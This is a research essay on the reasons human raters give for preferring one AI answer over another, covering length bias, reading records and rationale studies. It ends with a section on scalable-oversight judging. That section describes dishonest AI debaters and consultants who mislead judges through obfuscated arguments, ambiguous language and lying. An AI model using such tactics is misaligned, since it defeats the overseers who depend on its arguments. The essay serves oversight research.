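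*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeechPref, a dataset built from about 20,000 pairs of answers meant for voice assistants. Raters had to listen to both answers in full before choosing, then briefly explain their choice. The researchers wanted the explanations partly for quality control, a more modest aim than finding out what caused the choice.

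Both HelpSteer datasets exclude pairs on which raters disagreed widely. For the earlier dataset, this removed 10% of the pairs. That is reasonable for training a reward model, but a researcher who wants to know why raters disagree should keep those pairs, because the raters' reasons for them are the most useful.

### What form the reason should take

A text box lets raters mention things the developer hadn't thought of, but they may also write nothing useful. A minimum length only partly prevents this, since "Response B is better because it is a better response" would meet a ten-word minimum without giving a reason.

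Tick boxes are quicker to fill in and easy to count, but they can suggest reasons that the rater may not have had, as leading questions do in interviews. The list also limits the reasons raters can give. If the only options are "accurate", "helpful" and "clear", someone who liked the bullet points will probably tick "clear". A better list would include "easier to scan" and "more detailed", appear in random order, and leave space for other reasons.

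Raters can also point to the text that decided their judgment. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Why Is That Relevant?* with crowdworkers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support each judgment. Software can easily check that these sentences come from the page, but it can't check an opinion this way.

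Quoting a passage works badly when a rater's reason is that something is missing. No single passage can show that a page never mentions dogs, for example. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, notes that some workers who judged a page irrelevant wrote "N/A". This is less of a problem with two AI answers, because a rater who thinks answer A left something out can highlight it in answer B. But a single passage can't show that a rater disliked an answer's length or layout. Some workers asked for a comment box as well. A highlighted passage with one sentence of explanation seems a sensible default for preference judgments.

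People give longer reasons in a voice note than in writing. At about 150 words a minute, an English speaker says 75 words in half a minute, more than *HelpSteer3-Preference* allowed. The extra words may include a second reason that affected the rater's choice, or one the rater thought of only to fill the remaining time.

### Reasons that made judgments better

For each of 700 web pages, McDonnell and colleagues collected five judgments from workers who gave a reason and five from workers who didn't. They compared both sets with existing expert judgments, without using the content of the reasons.

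| | No reason | Reason required |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The time comparison covers only workers who judged at least 20 pages. They were about 8% of all workers but did around half of the judging. Everyone was slower at first, and the time needed to give a reason took longer to fall. In an earlier study that Kutlu and colleagues cite, highlighting the most important words and phrases in film reviews doubled the time annotators needed.

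McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a worker who clicks at random still has to find a plausible quotation, which takes about as much effort as doing the job properly. Workers may also be more careful if they expect somebody to check. Either effect would improve the labels even if nobody read the reasons.

Accuracy may also have been higher when reasons were required because careless workers went elsewhere. Both versions of the task paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that people who expected the reasons to take longer may have avoided the task, abandoned it or rushed. They found a similar mix of experienced and inexperienced workers in both versions, and both groups were more accurate when reasons were required, so a change in experience is unlikely to explain the result. But experience doesn't show how careful a worker is, so careless workers may still have left.

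The benefit may also depend on having to find a quotation. Chang and colleagues found that asking for free-text justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues had workers justify an answer, read an argument for the opposite one and then reconsider. This generally raised accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further.

### Reasons that moved people away from the experts

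The best-known experiment in which giving reasons seemed to make people's judgments worse is in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). Forty-nine students rated strawberry jams, and those who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than the others did.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the experiment, in which students tasted five jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their degree subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who wrote about their degree and 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

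Wilson and Schooler also had 243 students choose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices further from expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler's explanation for the first result is that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to the wrong criteria, which they then use to choose. Their explanation for the second is that working through a long list of attributes makes the options seem more alike, since each has good and bad points.

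One weakness of the jam result is that most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have confused one with another. Five people in an early version wrote their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to be conclusive. Raters can avoid this confusion if both answers stay on the screen.

The effect does not always appear. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009), 153 students rated imaginary apartments under four conditions. Some spent four minutes listing reasons for and against each apartment, and their ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. These students had been told that nobody would collect their lists, so they did not need reasons that would impress anyone.

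### How both results can be true

The two tasks needed different kinds of thinking. The evidence that a web page is relevant is on the page, but a worker paid five cents may not look for it. Having to quote something makes the worker read. The jam tasters had already tasted the jam, so asking them for reasons gave them no new evidence and only pushed them towards whatever was easy to put into words. A student can easily write about chunkiness, but may have liked the jam for a flavour they couldn't name.

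McMackin and Slovic (2000) tested this idea in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* and found that thinking about reasons made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one.

Raters judge both factual and creative AI answers. A rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule will probably choose better if they have to point to the sentence that is wrong. With two poems, having to give a reason could push the rater towards the one whose merits are easier to name, perhaps because it rhymes. None of these experiments used AI answers, so both effects are predictions. A developer could test them by randomly assigning raters to give reasons or not, then comparing the two groups' choices separately for factual and creative prompts.

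Moving away from the experts is also not clearly a change for the worse. A student who prefers the jam that experts rank last isn't mistaken about their own taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that attitudes formed after thinking about reasons might even be better informed, but argue that the change can do harm. For a developer, any change may be a problem. People don't normally write a justification before deciding whether they like a chatbot's poem, so labels from raters who do may predict their reactions less well.

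### Before or after, always or sometimes

Asking raters for a reason influences their choice most when they are asked before choosing. Waiting until they can no longer change their choice protects that choice from the question's influence. But by the second or third pair, raters know they will be asked and may start to pick whichever answer is easier to defend.

When and how often to ask raters for reasons depends on the purpose. A developer who mainly wants more careful labels on factual questions should tell raters in advance that they will have to explain every choice, because expecting to explain may be what makes them careful. If the goal is instead to understand ordinary, unexplained judgments, the developer should ask about a small random sample, perhaps one choice in twenty, and only after the choice is final. Raters will still know that they might have to explain themselves, but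 they will feel less pressure on any one choice.

Optional comments are a poor substitute for a random sample because raters are likely to write them when they feel strongly or have found an obvious error. As a result, the collected reasons will make the judgments look more clear-cut than they were.

Other questions on the page can also affect the reasons raters give. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored each of the two answers on five attributes before choosing between them. This resembles the condition in which Wilson and Schooler's students evaluated every attribute. It also gives raters words to use, so someone who has just scored "verbosity" is more likely to mention it as a reason. If the aim is to learn what raters notice unprompted, the choice and the reason should come before the attribute scores.

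### What a reason can show

Written reasons help reviewers catch mistakes. In an example from Kutlu and colleagues, the search was for dogs to adopt. A worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" but quoted a passage saying that the dogs listed there needed a new home. A second worker saw the quotation and corrected the label, which was evidently a slip. When reviewers could see the first worker's label and reason, they fixed 82% of the wrong labels and introduced no new errors.

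Reasons can also reveal a criterion missing from the instructions. Another reviewer lowered the rating of a dog rescue site because it was Australian and the searcher was probably in the United States, though the instructions did not mention a country. Whoever wrote the instructions could then decide whether location should count, which they would not have known to consider from the lower rating alone.

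The following invented reasons are for the earlier example, in which a user baking a cake asks what 180°C is in Fahrenheit. Both answers give the right temperature, but B adds headings, a note on preheating and a tip about fan ovens.

| Reason for choosing B | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| "A never gives the temperature in Fahrenheit" | The rater misread A |
| "B explains how to convert to Celsius" | The rater misread the question, and B as well |
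| "We're supposed to pick the longer one" | The rater misunderstood the guidelines, unless they do say that |
| "Both answers were informative but B was better overall" | Very little, and if the same sentence appears under 40 other pairs, the rater is pasting it |
| "B has a tip about fan ovens" | The rater noticed the tip, which may or may not have decided the choice |
| "B is more thorough" | The rater may mean the tip, the headings or just the length |

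A rater who calls an answer "thorough" could mean that it covers what the user needs, or that it looks complete because it has six headings. "Clear" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could refer to the explanation or to the white space around it. Whether a researcher concludes that raters care about content therefore depends on whether they count every "thorough" as a judgment of substance or as a remark about length. Asking "Which part made you say that?" usually adds only a few words. If the rater highlights the tip about fan ovens, it is fairly clear that they meant the content.

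Even a specific and true reason may have played no part in the choice, just as raters who missed a swap could praise real features of an answer they had rejected. The rater might have preferred B at first sight and found the tip while looking for something to write. A feature may also have mattered even if nobody mentioned it. A 50-word limit leaves room for one or two reasons, and most raters will give the ones that sound respectable.

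### Reasons written by a language model

In 2016, McDonnell and colleagues could assume that faking a reason took effort. A rater can now paste both answers into a chatbot and get a specific, well-written justification in seconds. The chatbot may well have chosen the preferred answer too, in which case the developer is collecting a model's preference instead of the human one it paid for.

Researchers sometimes openly use a model to generate reasons. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) gave GPT-4o a user's question, two answers and the user's choice, then asked it for the reason behind that choice. The resulting dataset covers 18,319 comparisons. This is an easy way to list reasons people might have had. But GPT-4o had no access to what the user was thinking, so its explanation is an outsider's guess, like those Nisbett and Wilson used as a baseline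 for self-knowledge. A useful check would be to tell the model that the user had picked the other answer. If it explains the false choice just as convincingly, its explanations are not evidence of why a particular person chose as they did.

In a third arrangement, the software drafts a reason that the rater can accept or edit. Kutlu and colleagues consider this for their own task and warn that poor suggestions could be worse than none, and that even good ones might lead people to accept a weaker reason than they would have found alone. Because accepting a draft takes one click, it shows only that the rater didn't object. Developers who use drafts should record the original text and every edit, and label the result as software-drafted so that nobody mistakes it for the rater's own account.

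Secret use of a chatbot is harder to spot. Software that detects AI writing has very little evidence in 10 to 50 words, so a record of how the text was entered is more useful than its style. Forty polished words that appear all at once, four seconds after the choice, deserve a closer look. So does a rater whose spelling and sentence length change overnight, or a group of raters who all begin by praising both answers and then name two advantages of the winner. The developer can also ask a few popular chatbots to justify the same choices and check whether a rater's reasons repeatedly match theirs.

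Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A rater may draft in another window, or write in their first language and use a translator. Asking a follow-up question is fairer than withholding pay. The rater can be asked to explain aloud, with the answers still on the screen, what they meant by a phrase in their reason. This takes a minute, and someone who wrote the reason should usually be able to do it. Routinely collecting reasons as voice notes makes pasting harder, though a rater can still read a chatbot's reason aloud.

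## Testing stated reasons against choices

When a rater writes that an answer is "more accurate", researchers can check whether accuracy drives the rater's choices. If it does, the rater should usually pick the more accurate answer, and should still pick it after researchers pad the other answer with filler. The rater should also have read the sentences that made it more accurate. To test these predictions, researchers need many choices from the same rater, edited versions of the answers and a record of what the rater read.

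### Fitting weights to a rater's choices

Researchers first score both answers in every pair on the features they care about. Experts can mark correctness, software can count words and headings, and people who don't know which answer won can score the tone. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict one rater's choices:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{P(B \text{ chosen})} = w_0 + w_1\,\Delta_{\text{correct}} + w_2\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + w_3\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + w_4\,\Delta_{\text{tone}}$$

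Each Δ is A's score minus B's, in standard deviations, and $w_0$ measures any tendency to pick the answer labelled A. With a length weight of 0.5, one standard deviation of extra length raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62% when the two answers are otherwise equal.

After the last pair, the rater reports how much each of the four features mattered, perhaps by dividing 100 points among them. Suppose a rater gives correctness 70 points and length 5, but the weights fitted to their choices are 0.3 for correctness and 0.9 for length. The report then doesn't match the choices, provided that the answers in enough pairs differed in correctness. If both answers in nearly every pair were correct, even a rater who checked facts carefully would have had few chances to favor the more correct one.

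Psychologists have compared people's stated reasons with their choices since at least the early 1970s, in a field called judgment analysis. Reilly and Doherty (1992) examined how to measure people's insight into their own judgments in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the older literature finds that people have real but partial insight, and that the amount depends on how researchers measure it.

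Participants in a study by Morris and colleagues gave quite accurate descriptions of how they chose homes and films, and the paper explains why earlier studies may have understated people's insight. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but only 40% of participants in the Morris study chose that way. A rater might also use a different rule, such as rejecting any answer with a factual error and otherwise choosing the longer one. The formula above describes that rater badly, so an accurate account of the rule could look like a mistake.

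### How many choices a stable estimate needs

*Sample Size Guidelines for Logistic Regression from Observational Studies with Large Population* describes a common rule of thumb of ten "events" per variable, where an event is usually the rarer of the two outcomes. With four features and choices split evenly between A and B, that means 80 choices. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) reject the rule in a paper whose title begins *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*. Their simulations showed that the problems with small samples also depend on other factors, including the total sample size.

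It is more useful to work out how precise the weights will be. When choices are close to evenly split and the features don't overlap, the standard error of each weight is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of choices. Suppose a rater's true length weight is 0.25, about the average among Chatbot Arena voters. With 80 choices, the 95% margin of error is about 0.44, so the estimate could easily come out negative. With 400 choices the margin is about 0.20, which is enough to show that length matters to this rater but not whether it matters a little or a lot.

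Overlapping features require more data. A standard correction divides the sample size by $1-\rho^2$, where ρ is the correlation between one feature and the others. If answer length and correctness have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample rises from 400 choices to nearly 800. Choosing pairs in which length and correctness vary independently costs less than collecting the extra labels.

Four hundred comparisons at two minutes each would take a rater more than 13 hours. Professional raters may already have made that many, so a developer could start by scoring the features of the answer pairs from those comparisons.

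Researchers who only want the average weight across raters need far fewer choices from each person. *Discrete choice experiment to determine preferences of decision-makers in healthcare* quotes a rule of thumb from Johnson and Orme. For a feature with two levels and options shown in pairs, the rule gives a total of 500 choices, so 50 raters could judge ten pairs each. But researchers can't tell from an average whether a particular rater described their own choices correctly.

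### Stated priorities and actual ratings

PRISM, the source of many of the inconsistent ratings discussed earlier, also allows this comparison. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its creators surveyed people about their preferences before the conversations, partly to see how far their ratings would differ from their stated preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 of these participants. Each had scored the importance of attributes such as factuality and creativity, then rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a 100-point scale.

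Length had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the other features and the model that wrote it. The survey did not include length, so a researcher who compared only the surveyed attributes would have missed this association.

Participants who said they put more emphasis on an attribute did not reliably give more weight in their ratings to the text feature meant to represent it. This does not show that stated priorities had little to do with ratings, because several of the features represented their attributes poorly. Chen and colleagues measured factuality, for example, by the density of numbers and capitalised words, which was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer.

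The result changed when the researchers used other participants' impressions of each model instead. For instance, people who gave factuality high priority tended to give relatively higher ratings to models that others had found factual. So when a rater's report doesn't match the fitted weights, the researchers may have measured the wrong thing. These impressions are also crude, since they describe whole models rather than individual answers, and a model that did well on one attribute usually did well on the rest.

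Participants' comments about length were more informative than their general priorities. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. This suggests asking raters both whether they like long answers and how much they value helpfulness.

Participants also scored how much each attribute had mattered when they chose their favourite answer. These scores were much more strongly associated with their own impressions of the answer (a standardised association of 0.55) than with its length (0.045). But longer answers seemed more factual to participants, so someone who says that factuality decided the choice may be honestly describing an impression that length helped to create. The 0.55 may also be somewhat inflated, because participants scored their impressions and their reasons in the same questionnaire.

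The researchers couldn't estimate reliable weights for individuals, who had a median of only six conversations each. When they split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately from each half, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.02. Their simulations showed that the correlation would be this low even if people's weights differed, and they found with a separate statistical model that the weights did differ. On that model's scale, the average length weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven marks longer answers down.

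The reasons, by contrast, were fairly consistent between the two halves, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. This may only mean that each rater has a settled idea of what a good reason is.

### Separating information from length

Even a precise weight is only an association, so researchers also need to change the answers themselves. When they change an answer's length, it matters what else changes.

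In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written to different standards of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In 300 of these pairs, the researchers then replaced the weaker document with a new version, so that the better document was now shorter by about the same amount as it had been longer. When the same lawyers judged the pairs again, the better document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

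Let *Q* be the advantage of quality and *L* the advantage of length. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. About two-thirds of the better document's original 20-point lead therefore went with length. The estimate is rough, since only 12 lawyers took part and the 95% interval for *L* runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points.

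Yang and colleagues don't call all of this bias, because a longer document may also contain more useful analysis. A lawyer who switched to the new version and called it "more thorough" could have been right.

In their original data, the better document won 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Lawyers may have responded to which document was longer rather than how much longer it was. If so, a regression used to fit weights should include a term for each.

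A two-by-two design separates words from facts. The researchers write four versions of one answer, as in this invented example for the user who is baking a cake at 180°C:

| | Fewer facts | More facts |
|---|---|---|
| **16 words** | 180°C is about 350°F, so set your oven to that before you put the cake in. | 180°C is about 350°F, or 325°F in a fan oven. Preheat it for about fifteen minutes. |
| **32 words** | The temperature that you are asking about, 180°C, works out at about 350°F, so what you will want to do is set your oven to that before you put the cake in. | The temperature that you are asking about, 180°C, works out at about 350°F, or 325°F if the oven you have is a fan oven. You should preheat it for about fifteen minutes. |

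Each rater compares only one version with the rival answer, which is the same for all raters, because a rater who saw two nearly identical answers would probably guess what the experiment was about. Comparing the columns shows how much the extra facts affect how often raters choose a version when length is fixed, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the extra words when the facts stay the same.

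Suppose the versions with fewer facts beat the rival 40% of the time when short and 49% when long, while those with more facts win 52% and 58% of the time. The extra facts then raise the win rate by 12 percentage points for the short answer and 9 for the long one, an average of 10.5. Padding raises it by 9 points for the answer with fewer facts and 6 for the one with more, an average of 7.5.

The same design shows what raters mean by "more thorough". If they use the phrase more often for versions with extra facts but not for padded ones, they are evidently describing content. If they use it more often when only padding is added, at least some raters are mistaking length for content.

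Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, ran most of such a design with descriptions of photographs. They padded a short description by telling a language model to "use more words but say the same thing as given". To add information, they had the model combine five people's descriptions of the same photograph. Thirty participants compared pairs of descriptions and clearly preferred the informative version to a padded one of similar length.

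The instructions warned participants that a long description might contain less information than a short one, and told them to take this into account. The experiment therefore shows that people can discount padding when warned about it, but ordinary raters may not. The design also lacked a short version with extra facts, so it could not measure the value of extra facts separately from added length.

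It is difficult to edit one feature of a text without changing others. One padded description began "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls", which adds no information but sounds so stilted that a rater might reject it for its style. Kapur and colleagues had a second group of people judge which descriptions were more specific, to confirm that the edits had worked. Researchers editing AI answers could have someone list the facts in each version and check that they are all true.

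### Recording what raters read

A rater can't have chosen an answer because of a passage that never appeared on the screen. If an answer requires scrolling, a simple log of scroll positions will show whether its ending came into view. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset that contains a much more detailed record.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of answers from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had three people judge each pair. The 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged ten pairs. The text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. The software recorded where the mouse was and for how long. To exclude passing movements and distractions, the researchers ignored any pause on a word that lasted less than 160 milliseconds or more than four seconds.

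Participants reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of trials, the rejected answer in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. The last part they reread was usually the answer they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that participants were confirming a decision they had already made.

Many participants also decided before reaching the end. They skipped more words later in the answers, particularly in answers they rejected. Stopping early is often reasonable, since one bad error may rule an answer out. But a rater who stops halfway will miss any correction or important warning at the end, so they can't reliably say that the answer lacked one.

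Participants who agreed with each other about a pair reread more, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two answers. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. The proportion of words participants read made no detectable difference to agreement.

De Langis and colleagues take the first result as a sign that careful review goes with better judgments. That may be true, but raters may also agree because they share a liking for long answers. Some pairs are also harder to judge, which could cause both slow reading and disagreement without either causing the other.

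PreferRead can't test most individual reasons, because participants only ticked a box such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise". A developer who wants to test reasons against reading records should ask raters to highlight the passage that decided their choice, then check whether they had revealed that passage before choosing. The record must end when the rater chooses, because raters may look for a reason afterwards.

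If a rater praises a passage that stayed blurred throughout, the stated reason is false. Researchers should check that the rater didn't reveal any of the passage, even briefly, because 160 milliseconds may be long enough to read a number. The rater might also have guessed the content from a heading, in which case the heading could have influenced the choice even though the passage did not.

A record that a rater read a passage is only weak evidence that the passage influenced the choice. In one trial, a participant chose an answer about flavouring beef patties after lingering over its odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon. The remark was probably not the reason for the choice, since people look longer at things that confuse them as well as at things they like. A rater can also see that an answer is long without revealing any of its text, so the record would not show whether length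 influenced the choice.

Reading through a small moving window may change how people judge answers. It slows them down, and several participants in a pilot study complained about this. It could also make them more attentive, or more likely to give up on a long answer. A control group that judged the same pairs in ordinary text would show whether the window affects choices.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, 200 raters each compare ten pairs of answers, then judge the same pairs again a week later. Before the second round, the researchers choose half of the pairs at random and pad the answer the rater rejected, without adding facts. They leave the other pairs unchanged. Raters write a reason after each choice in the second round.

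| Second round | Choices | Raters who switched answers | Reasons that mention length as an advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same answers as before | 1,000 | 20% | 1% |
| Rejected answer padded | 1,000 | 34% | 3% |

Without the plain repeat, a researcher might blame padding for all of the 34%. But raters often change their minds about identical answers, and 20% is fewer than the roughly one in three who did so in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The plain repeat measures switching that would happen anyway, so the difference between the rows is the effect of padding:

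$$34\% - 20\% = 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

With 1,000 choices in each row, the margin of error is about four points, or somewhat more because each rater contributed several choices.

The subtraction works for the group because chance decided which pairs to pad. Without the padding, about 20% of choices in the second row would have switched too. Padding may also have put off some raters who would otherwise have switched, so the 14 points are a net figure:

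$$\text{switches after padding} = \text{switches without padding} + \text{switches caused} - \text{switches prevented}$$

Padding must have caused at least 14 switches in every 100 choices. It could have caused as many as 34, but only if it also prevented all 20 switches that would have happened without it, which is hardly plausible.

The same subtraction can't show whether padding caused a single choice. When a rater switches to a padded answer, nobody can observe what that rater would have chosen on the same occasion without the padding. Even if padding never prevented a switch, 20 of every 34 switches would have happened anyway, so the chance that padding caused any particular switch is 41%.

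Testing one rater on many pairs would give only a rough estimate of how often padding sways that rater. With 50 padded pairs and 50 plain repeats, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, which is larger than the effect.

The last column shows how much the reasons leave out. Padding changed at least 140 of the 1,000 choices, but only 30 reasons mention length as an advantage. So the reasons for at least 110 of the changed choices don't mention length, although the researchers can't tell which 110. Some of those reasons may still be partly true. A rater who mentioned the tip about fan ovens may have liked it, even if the padding decided the choice.

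### What each combination means

Once researchers know what influences a set of choices, they can compare it with the reasons raters gave. In the table below, choices "follow substance" if changing the facts alters them much more than changing the padding or formatting does, and "follow surface" if the reverse is true. Both terms describe many choices, by one rater or a group, so the table's conclusions don't apply to any single label.

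| Reasons cite | Choices follow | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Substance | The reasons fit the choices. Raters may know what moved them, or they may have given the expected reason and happened to be right. The labels are reasonable evidence of substance for similar answers. |
| Substance | Surface | The reasons miss the main influence. Raters may be mistaken, may be hiding it, or may be reporting an honest impression that the surface feature created. Researchers should not use the reasons to vouch for the labels. |
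| Surface | Substance | The reasons overstate the surface feature. Raters may have named whatever was easiest to describe, or the layout may have helped them find the facts. A developer should not penalise the feature on the strength of these reasons alone. |
| Surface | Surface | The raters have correctly named the kind of feature that moves them. They may have misunderstood the instructions, or the feature may be useful for this task. An interview can help to settle which. |

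## Judges in scalable-oversight experiments

Scalable oversight aims to help people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided. For example, someone who can't read code may have to decide which of two AI-written programs is safe, relying mostly on what the AI systems tell them. Researchers test oversight methods on people they call judges, using questions with known answers so that they can count how often the judges are right.

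That count leaves out how a judge reached the verdict. A judge who correctly picks the safe program may have followed an argument that the other program leaks passwords, or may have trusted whichever system sounded more confident. But a more persuasive system could defend the leaking program just as confidently, and only a judge who had followed the argument would have a reason to reject it.

### Debate and assisted judging

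In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honest arguments should win, and training systems to win debates should make them more honest. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half.

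In assisted judging, the judge gets help, such as a model-written critique that lists the flaws in an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the models sometimes invent problems. A judge who accepts every criticism will therefore reject some sound work.

Judges can also question the model directly. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. The researchers suggested that strategies participants reported, such as cross-examining the model, had helped. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right.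 The simpler strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said might explain some of the gain.

The reanalysis shows why researchers shouldn't credit a strategy with success just because successful people say they used it. But cross-examination may not have done any harm, since people probably asked more about the questions they found hardest.

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always. Showing arguments for both answers before the conversation gave no overall advantage, though it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. A judge who truthfully writes "I looked it up" may still have looked mainly for evidence that supported the model's answer.

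### What the debate studies recorded

The first human experiments were designed to find weaknesses in debate. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described small debates about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, which later researchers have mostly cited for the ways debate failed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these failures, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could give a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. Dishonest debaters could also win by using ambiguous language. A judge who carefully follows an argument step by step can therefore still be misled.

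Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates in 2022. Their judges had 90 seconds with a long passage and saw arguments about a difficult question on it. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges may have learned more by skimming the passage and paid little attention to the debaters. A think-aloud could have tested this guess about what the judges were doing.

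Four later studies compared debate with consultancy and found judges more accurate after debate. Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters. The other three studies, which used AI debaters, are *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

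| Study | Task | Judges | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | What judges recorded |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Questions about stories the judges couldn't read | 19 people, who also debated | 84% | 74% | Comments and probabilities every round, and an explanation after seeing the right answer |
| Khan and colleagues | Similar questions | 21, selected from 30 | 88% | 78% | Confidence, and explanations that the researchers used to select judges |
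| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 68 in consultancy, 51 of them also in debate | 70.1% | 60.0% | Confidence before and after, comments every round, and a final written reason |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about science and technology | 92 in debate, 80 in consultancy | 57.6% | 48.8% | Confidence before and after |

The accuracy figures aren't comparable between studies because the questions differ. For instance, judges in Khan and colleagues' study were right 60% of the time without help, while judges in the debate group of Carro and colleagues' study started below 50%.

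### A judge's reasons, round by round

One transcript that Michael and colleagues published shows how much a running record can reveal. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A correctly said he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, while Debater B said he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

After the first round, the judge gave B a 70% chance of being right because A "didn't mention arms at all". But A had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms and ammunition". When A complained, the judge apologised and raised A's chances to 60%. A then quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and the judge raised A's chances to 99%.

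The judge gives three reasons in the final comment: a feeling that the story would have this twist, the fact that A's evidence came later in the story than B's, and B's failure to contest it. Any of them could have been the main reason for the decision. The first is a hunch about spy stories. B's silence is better evidence, because debate relies on each side to expose the other's mistakes, but it means little if B is a poor debater.

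After each session, once judges had seen the correct answer, they also filled in a form explaining why they had been right or wrong and rating how sound their reasoning had been. Judges who have just learned that they were right will probably describe their reasoning more favourably than those who have just learned that they were wrong. The debaters also rated the judge's reasoning, which adds an outside view, but they had just won or lost, and that may have influenced their ratings.

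### Right verdicts for doubtful reasons

Michael and colleagues examined every session with human debaters or consultants in which the judge was wrong, and tagged the likely causes. Judges had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates they misjudged, and the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition in 29%. Judges had relied on superficial behaviour in 13% and been persuaded by rhetoric or style in 8%. The percentages imply about 24 misjudged debates, so the last two figures represent three debates and two. In consultancy, the main problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the errors.

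These tags suggest that judges went wrong more often because they missed arguments than because they were swayed by style. But the researchers tagged only wrong verdicts, so they would not have caught cases where a judge reached the right verdict because the honest debater sounded confident.

The results with AI consultants suggest that some right verdicts rested on fragile cues. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. The group's feedback sessions produced the advice to be suspicious of an AI that gave few quotations and to ask it about the other answer, because its replies often revealed that it was lying. This was good advice for judging a 2023 model that was bad at lying, but it would not help against a system that lies well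 and quotes often.

Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both used explanations to choose their judges. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 people, based partly on the quality of their explanations and partly on how well they agreed with one another, to avoid selecting on correct answers. Rahman and colleagues invited 51 of their 68 consultancy judges back for debate, giving priority to those who engaged thoughtfully and articulated their reasoning well. Both procedures depend on people who explain themselves well also judging well. The choice blindness experiments give some reason to doubt this, since participants were about as fluent in defending choices they had not made as in defending their real ones.

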